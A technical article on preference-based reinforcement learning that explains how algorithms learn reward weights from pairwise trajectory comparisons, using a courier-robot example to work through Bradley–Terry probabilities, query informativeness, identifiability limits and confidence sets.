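# Reinforcement learning from trajectory comparisons: how algorithms choose what to ask

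## Learning a task from comparisons of behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Normally a designer supplies the reward as a numerical function. Writing that function is often the hardest part, because an agent that optimises a badly specified reward can score well while behaving in ways nobody wanted. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the designer doesn't have to write one. Instead, an evaluator, usually a person, watches recordings of two of the agent's attempts and says which is better. The method is also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a name that became widely known through its use on language models.

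People can often compare two attempts at a task that they could neither demonstrate nor score. A passenger who cannot drive can still tell which of two rides was smoother. But each comparison takes time and gives at most one bit of information, so an agent that asks about the wrong pairs may use up its evaluator's time before it learns much.

### The setting

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state (possibly random), a transition law and a reward function. At each step the agent observes the state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward r(s, a). For a robot that delivers parcels in a town, the state records where the robot is, what it carries and who is walking nearby. Its actions are to drive, turn,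 wait or hand over a parcel. Pedestrians move unpredictably, so the same action in the same state can lead to different next states.

A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action in each state, sometimes at random. Running a policy once produces a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), the record of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. When runs have no fixed end, researchers usually multiply the reward at step h by γʰ, with a discount γ between 0 and 1, so that the sum stays finite. A policy can produce different trajectories, and its value V(π) is the average return over them. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value, V*. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a reward function still determines which policy is optimal, but the agent never observes it.

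Suppose the person who judges the courier robot cares about two features of its behaviour, deliveries and near-misses with pedestrians, and weighs them 1 and −2. The return of a run is then the number of deliveries minus twice the number of near-misses. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume a reward of the same linear form, with any number of features and an unknown vector of weights. Five runs of the robot will serve as examples throughout:

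| Trajectory | Deliveries | Near-misses | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 5 | −10 |

The robot can count deliveries and near-misses, but it does not have the weights. Until it learns them, it cannot tell that C, the busiest run, is worth no more than D, in which it never leaves the depot.

### The loop

A query is a request for the evaluator to say which of two trajectories is better. The trajectories may be whole runs or short clips. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) used pairs of clips that began in the same state, most of them ten steps long. They reasoned that an expert can take in a short clip more easily than a complete solution.

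Learning proceeds in rounds. The agent first runs its policies to record trajectories. In the protocol of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, it selects two policies and runs each to obtain a trajectory. Next it picks a pair of trajectories to ask about. In the simplest algorithms this is the pair it has just recorded, while others record many pairs and ask about only a few. The evaluator answers with a label, 1 if the first trajectory is better and 0 if the second is. The agent adds the pair and its label to the data and updates its estimate of the reward, typically by finding the weights that make all the answers so far most probable. It then improves its policy, which it can do by running an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm with the estimate in place of the true reward. The improved policy produces new trajectories for the next round.

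If the courier robot's first two runs are A and B, the evaluator will probably choose B. B has one fewer delivery and one fewer near-miss than A, so choosing it is evidence that a near-miss lowers the return by more than a delivery raises it. The algorithm adjusts its reward estimate accordingly, and the next policy takes quieter streets. The choice is evidence rather than proof because evaluators make mistakes, most often when the two returns are close. Most of the theory assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of each answer depends on the difference in returns.

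Some algorithms don't estimate a reward. Wilson and colleagues assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever clip looks more like that policy's behaviour, and they inferred the policy directly from the expert's answers.

### Two costs

Interaction complexity counts the episodes or steps that the agent runs, and query complexity counts the comparisons that it requests from the evaluator. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) counts the two separately because human answers are often harder to obtain. For example, a computer can simulate a thousand delivery runs overnight, but a thousand comparisons at half a minute each would take a person more than eight hours of work.

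How much extra simulation is worth doing to save one question depends on the application, and algorithms make different assumptions about it. Wilson and colleagues assumed a simulator that can start from any state and run any policy, so generating trajectories takes almost no effort. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that running an experiment takes as much effort as asking about it, as it may when a robot works alongside people whose reactions nobody can simulate well. Their algorithm runs two trajectories and asks one question in every round. In Wu and Sun's *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023), the learner records a pair of trajectories before deciding whether to ask about it, and the number of queries is one of the quantities to minimise. When simulation is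 easy, it makes sense to generate far more trajectories than anyone will ever look at, and much of the work on query selection relies on using extra simulation to reduce the number of questions.

### Two goals

An agent can aim to lose little while it learns, or to end up with a good policy. The measure for the first aim is regret. In each round the agent runs two policies, πₜ and πₜ′, and forgoes the difference between the optimal value and the value of each. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues average the two shortfalls and add them up over T rounds:

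R(T) = ½ Σₜ [ (V* − V(πₜ)) + (V* − V(πₜ′)) ]

The second aim concerns only the policy π̂ that the agent delivers at the end, whose suboptimality is V* − V(π̂). Theorists often state this aim in "probably approximately correct" (PAC) form, which requires the suboptimality to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose no courier policy does better than one that always produces B, so that V* = 2. A round that compares a policy that always produces A with one that always produces G adds (1 + 12)/2 = 6.5 to the regret. If the robot is learning on real streets, the five near-misses in G involve real pedestrians, so it is fair to count them. If it is learning in a simulator, they harm nobody, and only the final policy matters. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) make the same distinction between medical trials and cosmetics in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*.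 Every trial patient who receives the worse treatment for a severe disease is a loss, whereas a firm testing several formulas for a cream cares only about the one it will sell.

The goals overlap because an agent with low regret must have run good policies most of the time. If one draws a policy at random from all those it ran, the expected suboptimality of that policy is R(T)/T. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Beyond No Regret*, note that this conversion achieves the best possible rate in the worst case over all MDPs, but that on particular MDPs it can take far more episodes than necessary. In their example, action a₁ is the better choice from the start state; it usually leads to state s₁ but leads to s₂ with a small probability p. Action a₂ earns less and always leads to s₂. To identify the optimal policy, the agent must find out which action is best in s₂ as well as in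 s₁. A low-regret agent almost always plays a₁, so in K episodes it sees s₂ only about pK times. If the actions available in s₂ differ in value by Δ, telling them apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² visits, and therefore 1/(pΔ²) episodes. An agent that does not need to keep regret low can play a₂ and find the best action in s₂ after about 1/Δ² episodes, which is a hundred times faster when p = 0.01.

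A policy that plays a₁ and then blunders in s₂ loses only about pΔ per episode on average, so the difference in this example matters only to someone who wants the policy right to within that margin or has special reason to care about rare situations.

Bubeck and colleagues had earlier proved a related result for bandits, problems with a single state and several options of unknown average payoff. The lower the regret a strategy guarantees, the larger the error its final recommendation must have. The best possible regret grows like the logarithm of the number of trials n. When n is large, strategies that achieve this regret have a recommendation error that shrinks at best like a power of n, while the error from trying every option equally often shrinks exponentially. The same paper shows that the low-regret strategies can give the better recommendation when n is small or moderate, which matters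 when the budget is a few dozen answers.

Both results assume that the agent sees numerical rewards. Comparisons add another reason for conflict. As Novoseller and colleagues point out, the agent incurs regret for every trajectory it runs, but it learns about the reward only from the difference between the two it compares. A courier robot that produces B twice in a round incurs no regret, but it also learns nothing because the evaluator has no grounds for choosing.

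Schlaginhaufen and colleagues give two variants of their algorithm. Both draw a reward at random in each round and train a policy on it. The variant for low regret centres the draw on the current estimate, so its policies tend to be good. The variant for a good final policy centres the draw on zero, so it ignores what has looked best so far and explores behaviour whose value is still uncertain. Its regret may grow in proportion to T, but its final policy is within roughly 1/√T of optimal, ignoring constants and logarithms. They leave open whether a single algorithm could achieve both goals.

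### How the problem differs from dueling bandits

The dueling bandit is an older and simpler form of learning from comparisons. In each round, the learner picks any two options from a fixed set and receives a noisy report of which one won. Xu and colleagues describe this as essentially the one-state version of preference-based reinforcement learning. Adding more states makes several easy parts of the problem hard.

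A learner in a dueling bandit can directly request a comparison of any two options. A courier robot that wants to compare trajectories B and C must first produce a run like C, with four deliveries and two near-misses, in traffic it is still learning to predict. The robot can choose only a policy, and the environment turns that policy into a trajectory at random. Treating each policy as a bandit option doesn't help, because there are too many policies. A town with 100 street corners and four directions to choose from at each has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, deterministic policies.

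Random dynamics can also make honest answers misleading. Suppose a reckless policy produces A nine times in ten and G otherwise. Its value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, slightly worse than staying in the depot and producing D every time. Yet an evaluator who never makes a mistake will prefer the reckless policy's trajectory in nine comparisons out of ten. Xu and colleagues give an example of this kind and prove the stronger result that, even with error-free comparisons of trajectories, three policies can form a cycle in which each loses to the next more often than not.

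Their algorithms compare policies by counting such wins, so they rely on the assumption that the better policy wins more than half the time, by a margin at least proportional to the gap in value. The reckless courier violates this assumption. An algorithm that uses the answers to estimate the weights of deliveries and near-misses is less vulnerable to such cases. Once it has good weights and knows how often the reckless policy ends in G, it can compute that policy's value without counting wins.

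In a bandit, an answer concerns the two options named, but in an MDP it concerns the summed rewards of two whole trajectories, each perhaps hundreds of steps long. The evaluator does not say which steps made the difference, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Novoseller and colleagues describe a trajectory by how often it visits each combination of state and action, and give every combination its own unknown reward. In the town with 100 corners and four directions, the algorithm must therefore estimate 400 rewards from one bit per query. Using the courier's two features reduces the unknowns to two, but somebody had to know in advance that deliveries and near-misses were what mattered.

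### Origins

Early work on this loop came from robotics. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, a robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the robot uses the rankings to build its next candidate, all without a simulator. In their next paper, *APRIL* (2012), the robot actively chooses which policy to demonstrate. On two test problems, with a program standing in for the expert, this method needed about fifteen rankings to match a rival that learned from an expert's demonstration. The same year, Wilson and colleagues introduced queries about short clips and found that choosing the clips actively could be much more efficient than choosing them at random. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues applied the approach to deep neural networks, training agents on Atari games and simulated robots. Around 2020, Novoseller and colleagues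 proved the first regret bound, which holds only as the learning time approaches infinity, and Xu and colleagues proved the first guarantees for a finite number of steps and comparisons. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee followed with finite-time regret bounds in *Dueling RL* (2021).

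## What one comparison reveals about the reward

To learn from an evaluator's answers, an algorithm needs a model of how those answers depend on the reward. The usual model is one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. The choice of model determines how much an algorithm can learn from each query and which properties of the reward it can never learn.

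### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between the two returns into a probability:

P(τ preferred to τ′) = σ(return of τ − return of τ′), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve and equals ½ when the returns are equal. If the reward is linear in features, the return of a trajectory is ⟨θ, φ(τ)⟩, where θ is the vector of weights, φ(τ) is the sum of the features along the trajectory, and the angle brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add". The probability is then σ(⟨θ, x⟩), where x = φ(τ) − φ(τ′) is the feature difference.

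The courier robot's evaluator has weights θ = (1, −2) for deliveries and near-misses. Trajectory A has one more delivery and one more near-miss than B, so the feature difference is x = (1, 1) and the return difference is ⟨θ, x⟩ = −1. The evaluator prefers A with probability σ(−1) = 0.27 and B with probability 0.73. C and D have equal returns, so the evaluator prefers each with probability 0.5. B's return is 12 higher than G's, so the evaluator wrongly prefers G about six times in a million.

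The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. With θ = (10, −20), the evaluator would have the same tastes but would choose A over B only about once in 22,000 comparisons. Some versions of the model divide the returns by a "temperature" that sets how noisy the answers are. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) leaves out the temperature because rescaling the reward has the same effect. Returns in this model are therefore measured in units of the evaluator's noise. The evaluator chooses a trajectory 73% of the time if its return is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3.

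The model also rules out cycles among trajectories. As Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note, if one trajectory usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, then the first beats the third more reliably than it beats the second. For example, B beats A with probability 0.73, A beats D with the same probability, and B beats D with probability 0.88. The cycles that Xu and colleagues constructed are between policies, each of which produces different trajectories at random.

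### The information in one answer

The log-probability of an answer y (1 if the evaluator prefers τ, 0 otherwise) is

y log σ(⟨θ, x⟩) + (1 − y) log σ(−⟨θ, x⟩)

Differentiating once with respect to θ gives (y − σ(⟨θ, x⟩)) x, the surprise in the answer times the feature difference. Differentiating again gives −σ′(⟨θ, x⟩) x xᵀ, where σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is the slope of the logistic curve. The second derivative measures how fast the fit gets worse as θ moves away from its best value. If it gets worse quickly, only a small range of weights is plausible. Statisticians call the negative of the second derivative, averaged over possible answers, the Fisher information:

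I(x) = σ′(⟨θ, x⟩) x xᵀ

The formula does not depend on the answer y, so an algorithm with a rough idea of θ can estimate how informative a query will be before making it. The total information from separate answers is the sum of the information from each.

The formula has two factors, the slope σ′ and the matrix x xᵀ. The slope is largest, at ¼, when both answers are equally likely, and shrinks towards zero as one answer becomes certain. The matrix depends on how the trajectories differ. For example, suppose a delivery is known to be worth 1 and the algorithm is estimating the weight of a near-miss, which is really −2. The information per answer is then σ′ times the square of the difference in near-misses. Dividing 100 by this information gives roughly the number of answers needed to estimate the weight with a standard error of 0.1.

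| Pair | x | Chance that the first wins | Slope σ′ | Information per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | (1, 1) | 0.27 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 510 |
| C, D | (4, 2) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 100 |
| B, G | (2, −5) | 0.999994 | 0.000006 | 0.00015 | 650,000 |
| B, another run with B's features | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | no number suffices |

Comparing C with D is the best query in the table, although nobody can predict the answer. If a near-miss had weight −1.5, C would be ahead by 1 and would win 73% of the time. If the weight were −2.5, C would win 27% of the time. An even split over many answers is therefore good evidence that, for this evaluator, one near-miss offsets two deliveries. By contrast, B would beat G more than 99.99% of the time at either weight.

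Comparing two runs that both have B's features also gives a 50/50 answer, but it does so for every θ, so the answer provides no information about the weights. An algorithm that looked only for unpredictable answers could not distinguish this useless query from C against D.

Fisher information describes what happens close to the true weights. At the start, when the algorithm doesn't know whether the evaluator likes or dislikes near-misses, it is worth asking the evaluator to compare B and G. If a near-miss had weight +1, G would win 95% of the time, so a single vote for B makes that weight very unlikely, and the algorithm would learn little by asking again.

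Making two trajectories more different increases x but can also make the answer more certain. When one run has t more deliveries and t more near-misses than the other, as in pairs like A and B, the return difference is −t and the information about the near-miss weight is t²σ′(t). This is 0.20 for t = 1, 0.42 for t = 2, 0.41 for t = 3, and 0.005 for t = 10. It peaks at about t = 2.4, where the evaluator favours the better run 92% of the time, so a tie is not always the most informative query.

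When both weights are unknown, no single query is enough, because x xᵀ has rank one. Comparing C with D determines the ratio of the weights but not their size, since (10, −20) also predicts a coin flip. Comparing A with B as well determines the size. If the algorithm knew both probabilities exactly, it could invert σ to get θ₁ + θ₂ = −1 from A and B, and 4θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 0 from C and D. The only solution is (1, −2).

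### How flat the curve can get: κ

The algorithm can compute x xᵀ exactly, but σ′ depends on the unknown θ. Proofs therefore usually assume the smallest possible slope. They define κ as the largest value of 1/σ′(z) over all possible return differences z, so every answer provides at least x xᵀ/κ of information.

For the logistic curve, 1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z). If return differences can be as large as R in either direction, then

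κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R)

| Largest return difference R | κ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 150 |
| 10 | 22,000 |
| 12 (B against G) | 163,000 |

*Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* uses the same formula with R equal to the episode length H, because its reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Doubling an episode from five steps to ten therefore multiplies κ by almost 150. κ grows this way because the logistic curve flattens out. If trajectory returns lie between 0 and 1 and the probability of winning is instead a straight line, (z + 1)/2, κ is just 2.

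κ appears as a factor in many bounds on the number of queries, but it describes the least informative pair that could arise. The courier's κ is at least 163,000 because G exists, yet the slope for C against D is still ¼. In Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, the corresponding quantity is the smallest slope, α = 1/κ. They conjecture that a more local measure of the slope could replace it and reduce the exponential dependence on episode length.

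### What no number of answers can settle

Even if the evaluator answered every query infinitely often, so that the algorithm knew each probability exactly, several reward functions might still fit those probabilities. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which ones do, and whether the ambiguity matters for choosing a policy.

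The simplest case is a constant shift. Adding 0.2 to the reward of every step raises the return of every ten-step clip by 2, so no comparison between ten-step clips changes. The shift also doesn't change which policy is best if all episodes have the same length, but it can if the robot decides when to stop. Suppose each step on the road reduces the return by 0.1, and the robot can either deliver one parcel and park after ten steps, for a return of 0, or circle the block for fifty steps, for a return of −5. With the extra 0.2 per step, the returns become 2 and 5, so circling has the higher return. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons of summed rewards can fail to identify a suitable reward in tasks where trajectories from the same state can differ in length.

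An algorithm can also move reward along a trajectory without changing any comparison of complete runs. Instead of paying the courier 1 for each delivery, one could pay ½ for loading a parcel and ½ for handing it over. Every run that starts and ends with an empty van has the same return as before. The general form of this change is potential shaping. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and replaces the reward of a move from s to s′ by

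r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each intermediate Φ along a trajectory is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. In an infinite discounted trajectory, only −Φ(s₀) remains. If Φ is the same at every possible starting state, all returns shift by the same amount and the differences between them don't change. For the courier, Φ is half the number of parcels in the van.

Skalse and colleagues show that under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward up to this kind of shaping and up to the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach. Neither ambiguity affects the optimal policy in the environment where the comparisons took place. If the dynamics change, shaping still doesn't affect the optimal policy, but the rewards of previously unreachable transitions may. For example, if the town opens a new bridge, the learned reward for crossing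 it depends on how the algorithm extrapolated. Comparisons of clips of every length would also remove the ambiguity due to shaping. Their theorem on clips allows an empty clip, and since its return is zero, comparing it with a single step gives the reward of that step.

These theorems assume that the algorithm sees every relevant pair. With a finite set of items and no features, Bradley–Terry utilities can be estimated up to one constant only if a chain of wins leads from any item to any other, as *ResponseRank* (2025) recalls. If the evaluator compares downtown runs only with each other and suburban runs only with each other, the comparisons don't determine the utility gap between the two groups. Shared features help because a near-miss has the same weight downtown as in the suburbs.

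### Answers without noise, and noise of an unknown shape

Noisy answers can reveal more about the reward than error-free ones. Skalse and colleagues explain that, under the Bradley–Terry model, how often an evaluator makes mistakes depends on the size of the return difference, whereas error-free answers reveal only which return is larger. An error-free evaluator gives the same answers for θ = (1, −2) and θ = (10, −20), so its answers cannot identify the scale of the reward.

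Losing the scale does no harm by itself, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But a ranking may leave more than the scale undetermined. Wang and colleagues prove this with an example that has three final states. The evaluator always prefers s₁ to s₂ and s₂ to s₃. Action b leads to s₂, while action a leads to s₁ or s₃ with equal probability. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 for s₁, s₂ and s₃ fit the evaluator's answers and make b the better action, but rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 fit them equally well and make a the better action. The curve in this example is flat except for a jump at zero, so κ is infinite.

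The reckless courier, which produces A nine times in ten and otherwise G, poses the same problem. An error-free evaluator ranks A above D and D above G whether a near-miss has weight −2 or −1, but the policy is worth −0.1 with the first weight and 1.3 with the second. More varied trajectories would help here. Comparing D with a run of n deliveries and m near-misses shows whether one near-miss outweighs n/m deliveries, and repeating the comparison with different values of n/m narrows down the ratio between the two weights.

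Noise is useful only if we know how it depends on the returns. In another impossibility result, Wang and colleagues consider an evaluator who prefers s₁ to s₂ with probability 0.7, s₂ to s₃ with probability 0.8, and s₁ to s₃ with probability 0.903. A logistic curve fits these numbers with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A curve that rises with slope 1 up to a difference of 0.3 and about half as steeply afterwards fits them with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Suppose action b leads to s₂, and action a leads to s₁ with probability 0.61 and to s₃ otherwise. Action b is worth 0 under both curves, but a is worth −0.024 under the logistic curve and 0.005 under the other, so the curves disagree about which action is better. (The paper swaps the probabilities 0.61 and 0.39, which would make b better under both curves.) The curves disagree only when the probability of s₁ is between 0.60 and 0.62, so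 in this example a slightly wrong curve would rarely lead to a wrong choice.

The ambiguity becomes much worse if the noise can differ from pair to pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers evaluators who attend closely to some comparisons and hardly at all to others, and who may lean towards a default answer. In that model, an even split between C and D could mean that they are equally good, or that C is far better and the evaluator wasn't paying attention. The paper proves that if attention and defaults are unrestricted, any reward can fit any set of comparison probabilities. Collecting more answers of the same kind or using a larger reward model would not help.

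Forcing a choice can also hide a conflict between objectives. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let the evaluator say that two trajectories are equally good or that they are incomparable, for example because one is faster and the other safer. Their model learns a separate reward for each objective. However, fitting it is no longer a convex problem, and a constant shift is no longer the only ambiguity in the learned rewards.

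### Recovering a reward that fits every pair

In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) study how many answers it takes to learn everything that comparisons can reveal about the reward. They consider MDPs with S states, A actions and H steps, where each combination of state, action and step has its own unknown reward between 0 and R_max. The aim is to find a "compatible" reward, one that reproduces the evaluator's preference probabilities on every pair of trajectories.

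With error-free answers, the task amounts to ranking all SA state–action pairs at each step. An algorithm that must fix its queries in advance needs HSA(SA − 1)/2 of them in the worst case, enough to compare every state–action pair with every other at each step. An algorithm that chooses each query based on earlier answers can use the fact that preferences are transitive, as a sorting program does, and the lower bound drops to the order of HSA log₂(SA). In the courier's town, where SA is 400, this reduces the bound from 79,800 queries per step to roughly 3,500.

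If two state–action pairs are neighbours in the ranking, only a direct comparison shows which is better. Without that one query, a reward that fits all the other answers can be wrong by as much as R_max. This is the worst-case error in reward values, and it may not affect behaviour. For example, a courier that misjudges two turnings it never takes may still drive perfectly.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an algorithm given the exact probabilities would need only H(SA − 1) queries, or 399 per step in the same town. Inverting σ turns each probability into a difference between two rewards, and SA − 1 such differences can determine all the rewards at one step, up to a constant. With ordinary yes-or-no answers, the algorithm has to estimate each probability by repeating the query. Drago and colleagues' method needs at most about S⁴A⁴H/(ε²V²) answers, ignoring logarithmic factors, to get within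 ε of a compatible reward. Here V is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the queries it uses, and p is the probability that the first trajectory wins.

Since p(1 − p) is the slope σ′, the bound favours pairs that are nearly tied. The ideal set of queries compares each state–action pair with the next one in the ranking. Drago and colleagues find this counterintuitive and suggest that it may be a limitation of the Bradley–Terry model for this task. But the result follows from the formula for the information in an answer, because their queries all swap one state–action pair for another, so x always has the same length and only the slope varies.

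The algorithm does not know the ranking in advance, so it starts with all the pairs and drops those that are unlikely to belong to a good set. In simulations with three states and three actions, this phase took an average of 4,300 rounds when rewards went up to 1 and about 191,000 when they went up to 5, but the number varied greatly across the five random MDPs. The policies computed from the recovered rewards were close to optimal even at the loosest accuracy setting, because the number of answers required by the worst-case analysis was far higher than these problems needed.

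Finding one good policy is easier because the reward has to be accurate only where that policy goes. The courier has to learn that a distant suburb is no better than its usual route, but not how the suburb's streets compare with each other. Drago and colleagues take on the harder problem because a reward that is accurate everywhere can be reused by a different robot or after the environment changes. They also assume that the algorithm can construct any trajectory for a query, and they do not count the effort of doing so. Wang and colleagues instead allow queries only about trajectories that the agent has produced, since people may struggle to judge artificial ones.

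## Estimating the reward and its uncertainty

An algorithm needs an estimate of the reward to train a policy. It also needs to identify other reward functions that fit the answers almost as well, because a good next question is one for which these functions predict different answers.

### Fitting weights to the answers

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. It minimises the logistic loss, which is minus the sum of the Bradley–Terry log-probabilities of all the answers so far. An answer with probability p under the weights adds −log p to the loss, which is 0.05 for p = 0.95, 0.69 for p = 0.5 and 3.0 for p = 0.05. If the reward is linear in features, each term is a convex function of ⟨θ, x⟩, which is linear in θ, so the loss is convex in θ and has no local minima where an optimiser could get stuck. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out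 that standard methods such as L-BFGS minimise it efficiently.

The first few answers can still give strange estimates. Suppose the courier robot's evaluator prefers B to A. The feature difference is (1, 1), so the loss is log(1 + e^(θ₁ + θ₂)), which keeps falling as θ₁ + θ₂ goes to minus infinity. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid infinite weights by considering only vectors of length at most W. With W = 3, the estimate is (−2.1, −2.1). It has the right sign for near-misses but the wrong sign for deliveries, and a robot that acted on it would never leave the depot. If the evaluator then prefers B to D, the estimate moves to (1.1, −2.8), close to the true weights (1, −2).

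Suppose instead that the robot asks ten times about A and B and ten times about C and D. The evaluator picks A three times out of ten and splits evenly between C and D. The weights (0.85, −1.69) reproduce both frequencies exactly, and the bound no longer matters. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, recall that a finite best estimate exists only if every non-zero weight vector gets at least one answer wrong. They also prove how much data this takes when there are many features and the feature differences are Gaussian. The learner needs more than two answers per feature if the answers are pure noise, and even more if they follow the features closely, so it needs the bound for longer when the evaluator is reliable.

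Even with plenty of data, choosing actions by the best reward estimate alone can give poor results. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) constructs a bandit with four options in which a learner that picks the option with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many answers it has. If the learner instead lowers its estimates for poorly measured options, its loss shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of answers.

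### The design matrix and the confidence ellipsoid

The design matrix records what the algorithm has measured:

V = λI + Σ x xᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number that keeps V invertible. For any unit vector u, uᵀVu equals λ plus the sum of ⟨u, x⟩² over all queries, so it is large if the queried pairs often differed along u. After the twenty answers above, with λ = 1, the rows of V are (171, 90) and (90, 51).

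Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in the following ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂ in every round:

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂) ≤ β², with β² = κ [ log(1/δ) + d log(max{e, 2eWXn/d}) ] + 4λW²

In this formula, d is the number of features, X is the maximum length of a feature difference, and κ is the largest inverse slope of the preference curve. The radius β is therefore of order √(κ d log t) in round t.

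The ellipsoid's half-length along each axis is β divided by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue of V. For the courier the eigenvalues are 219 and 2.8, so the ellipsoid is about nine times as long as it is wide. The long axis points along (1, −1.9), almost the same direction as the true weights, so the twenty answers give a good estimate of the ratio of the two weights but a poor estimate of their overall size. This happens because the C–D comparisons, which determine only the ratio, contribute most to V.

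The estimate stays uncertain in a direction until the robot compares runs that differ along it. If all its runs were free of near-misses, every x would have zero as its second entry, and any weight for near-misses would fit the answers equally well. More such comparisons would not help, and the half-length in that direction would grow slightly because β increases with log t while the eigenvalue stays at λ.

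The proof starts from a tighter set. Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, show that the true weights are very unlikely to fit the data much worse than the best estimate does. With probability 1 − δ, their loss never exceeds the minimum by more than the expression in square brackets above. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues then use the fact that the loss curves upwards at least as fast as Σ x xᵀ/κ, so a small excess loss implies a small distance from θ̂. (Their proof omits a factor of ½ from the Taylor remainder, so the κ term in β² should be twice as large. The order of the radius stays the same.)

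This last step greatly enlarges the courier's confidence set. κ has to cover all weights of length up to 3, and these allow return differences of up to 16, so κ is about ten million. With δ = 0.05, β is more than 10,000 after twenty answers. The ellipsoid is then too large to exclude any of the weights the robot was considering, although its shape is already informative. The set of Lee and colleagues allows an excess loss of only 16.6. It already excludes the weights (2, 0), under which near-misses don't matter, because those weights have an excess loss of about 42.

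One can also build an ellipsoid from the second derivative of the loss at θ̂, which uses the estimated slope for each pair instead of the worst one. The radius of Lee and colleagues' version grows with a power of W, whereas κ grows exponentially with W. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues keep V because √κ appears in the regret bound anyway, and because V is easier to update. Each new query adds one term x xᵀ, and a standard formula updates V⁻¹ in about d² operations instead of the d³ needed to invert the matrix again. The algorithm can use V⁻¹ to compute its uncertainty about the return difference of any pair, which is β√(xᵀV⁻¹x).

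The guarantee holds only if the reward is linear in the known features. Suppose the evaluator values only the first three deliveries of a run. C is then worth −1 instead of 0, and loses to D 73% of the time. With enough answers about A–B and C–D, the estimate converges to (0.5, −1.5), although each of the first three deliveries is worth 1. The ellipsoid shrinks around these wrong weights as fast as it would around the right ones, because V depends on the questions, not the answers. The robot could discover the error by asking about B and D, since B would win 88% of the time instead of the 73% predicted from the estimate.

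### A posterior over the weights

A Bayesian algorithm starts with a prior distribution over weights and multiplies it by the probability of each answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use this approach for robots with linear rewards. For example, suppose a delivery is known to be worth 1 and five weights for a near-miss are equally likely at first. The evaluator prefers B to A and then, in a close call, C to D:

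| Weight of a near-miss | Prior | After B beats A | After C beats D |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 20% | 35% | 8% |
| −2 | 20% | 29% | 28% |
| −1 | 20% | 20% | 34% |
| 0 | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| +1 | 20% | 5% | 9% |

The prior keeps the estimate finite, and the posterior uses the actual slope of the preference curve for each pair, so κ doesn't appear. However, the algorithm has no guarantee that holds for every possible θ. The posterior has no simple formula, and a grid becomes too large with more than a few features, so Bıyık and colleagues represent the posterior by a set of sampled weight vectors. A query selector can then measure how much the samples' predicted answers to a candidate question differ.

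A posterior over a single θ also assumes that all the answers reflect one set of preferences. If one evaluator hates near-misses and another ignores them, the posterior will concentrate on a compromise that describes neither. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) extends the method to several weight vectors and the share of answers that come from each, which adds more unknowns to estimate.

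### Ensembles of neural reward models

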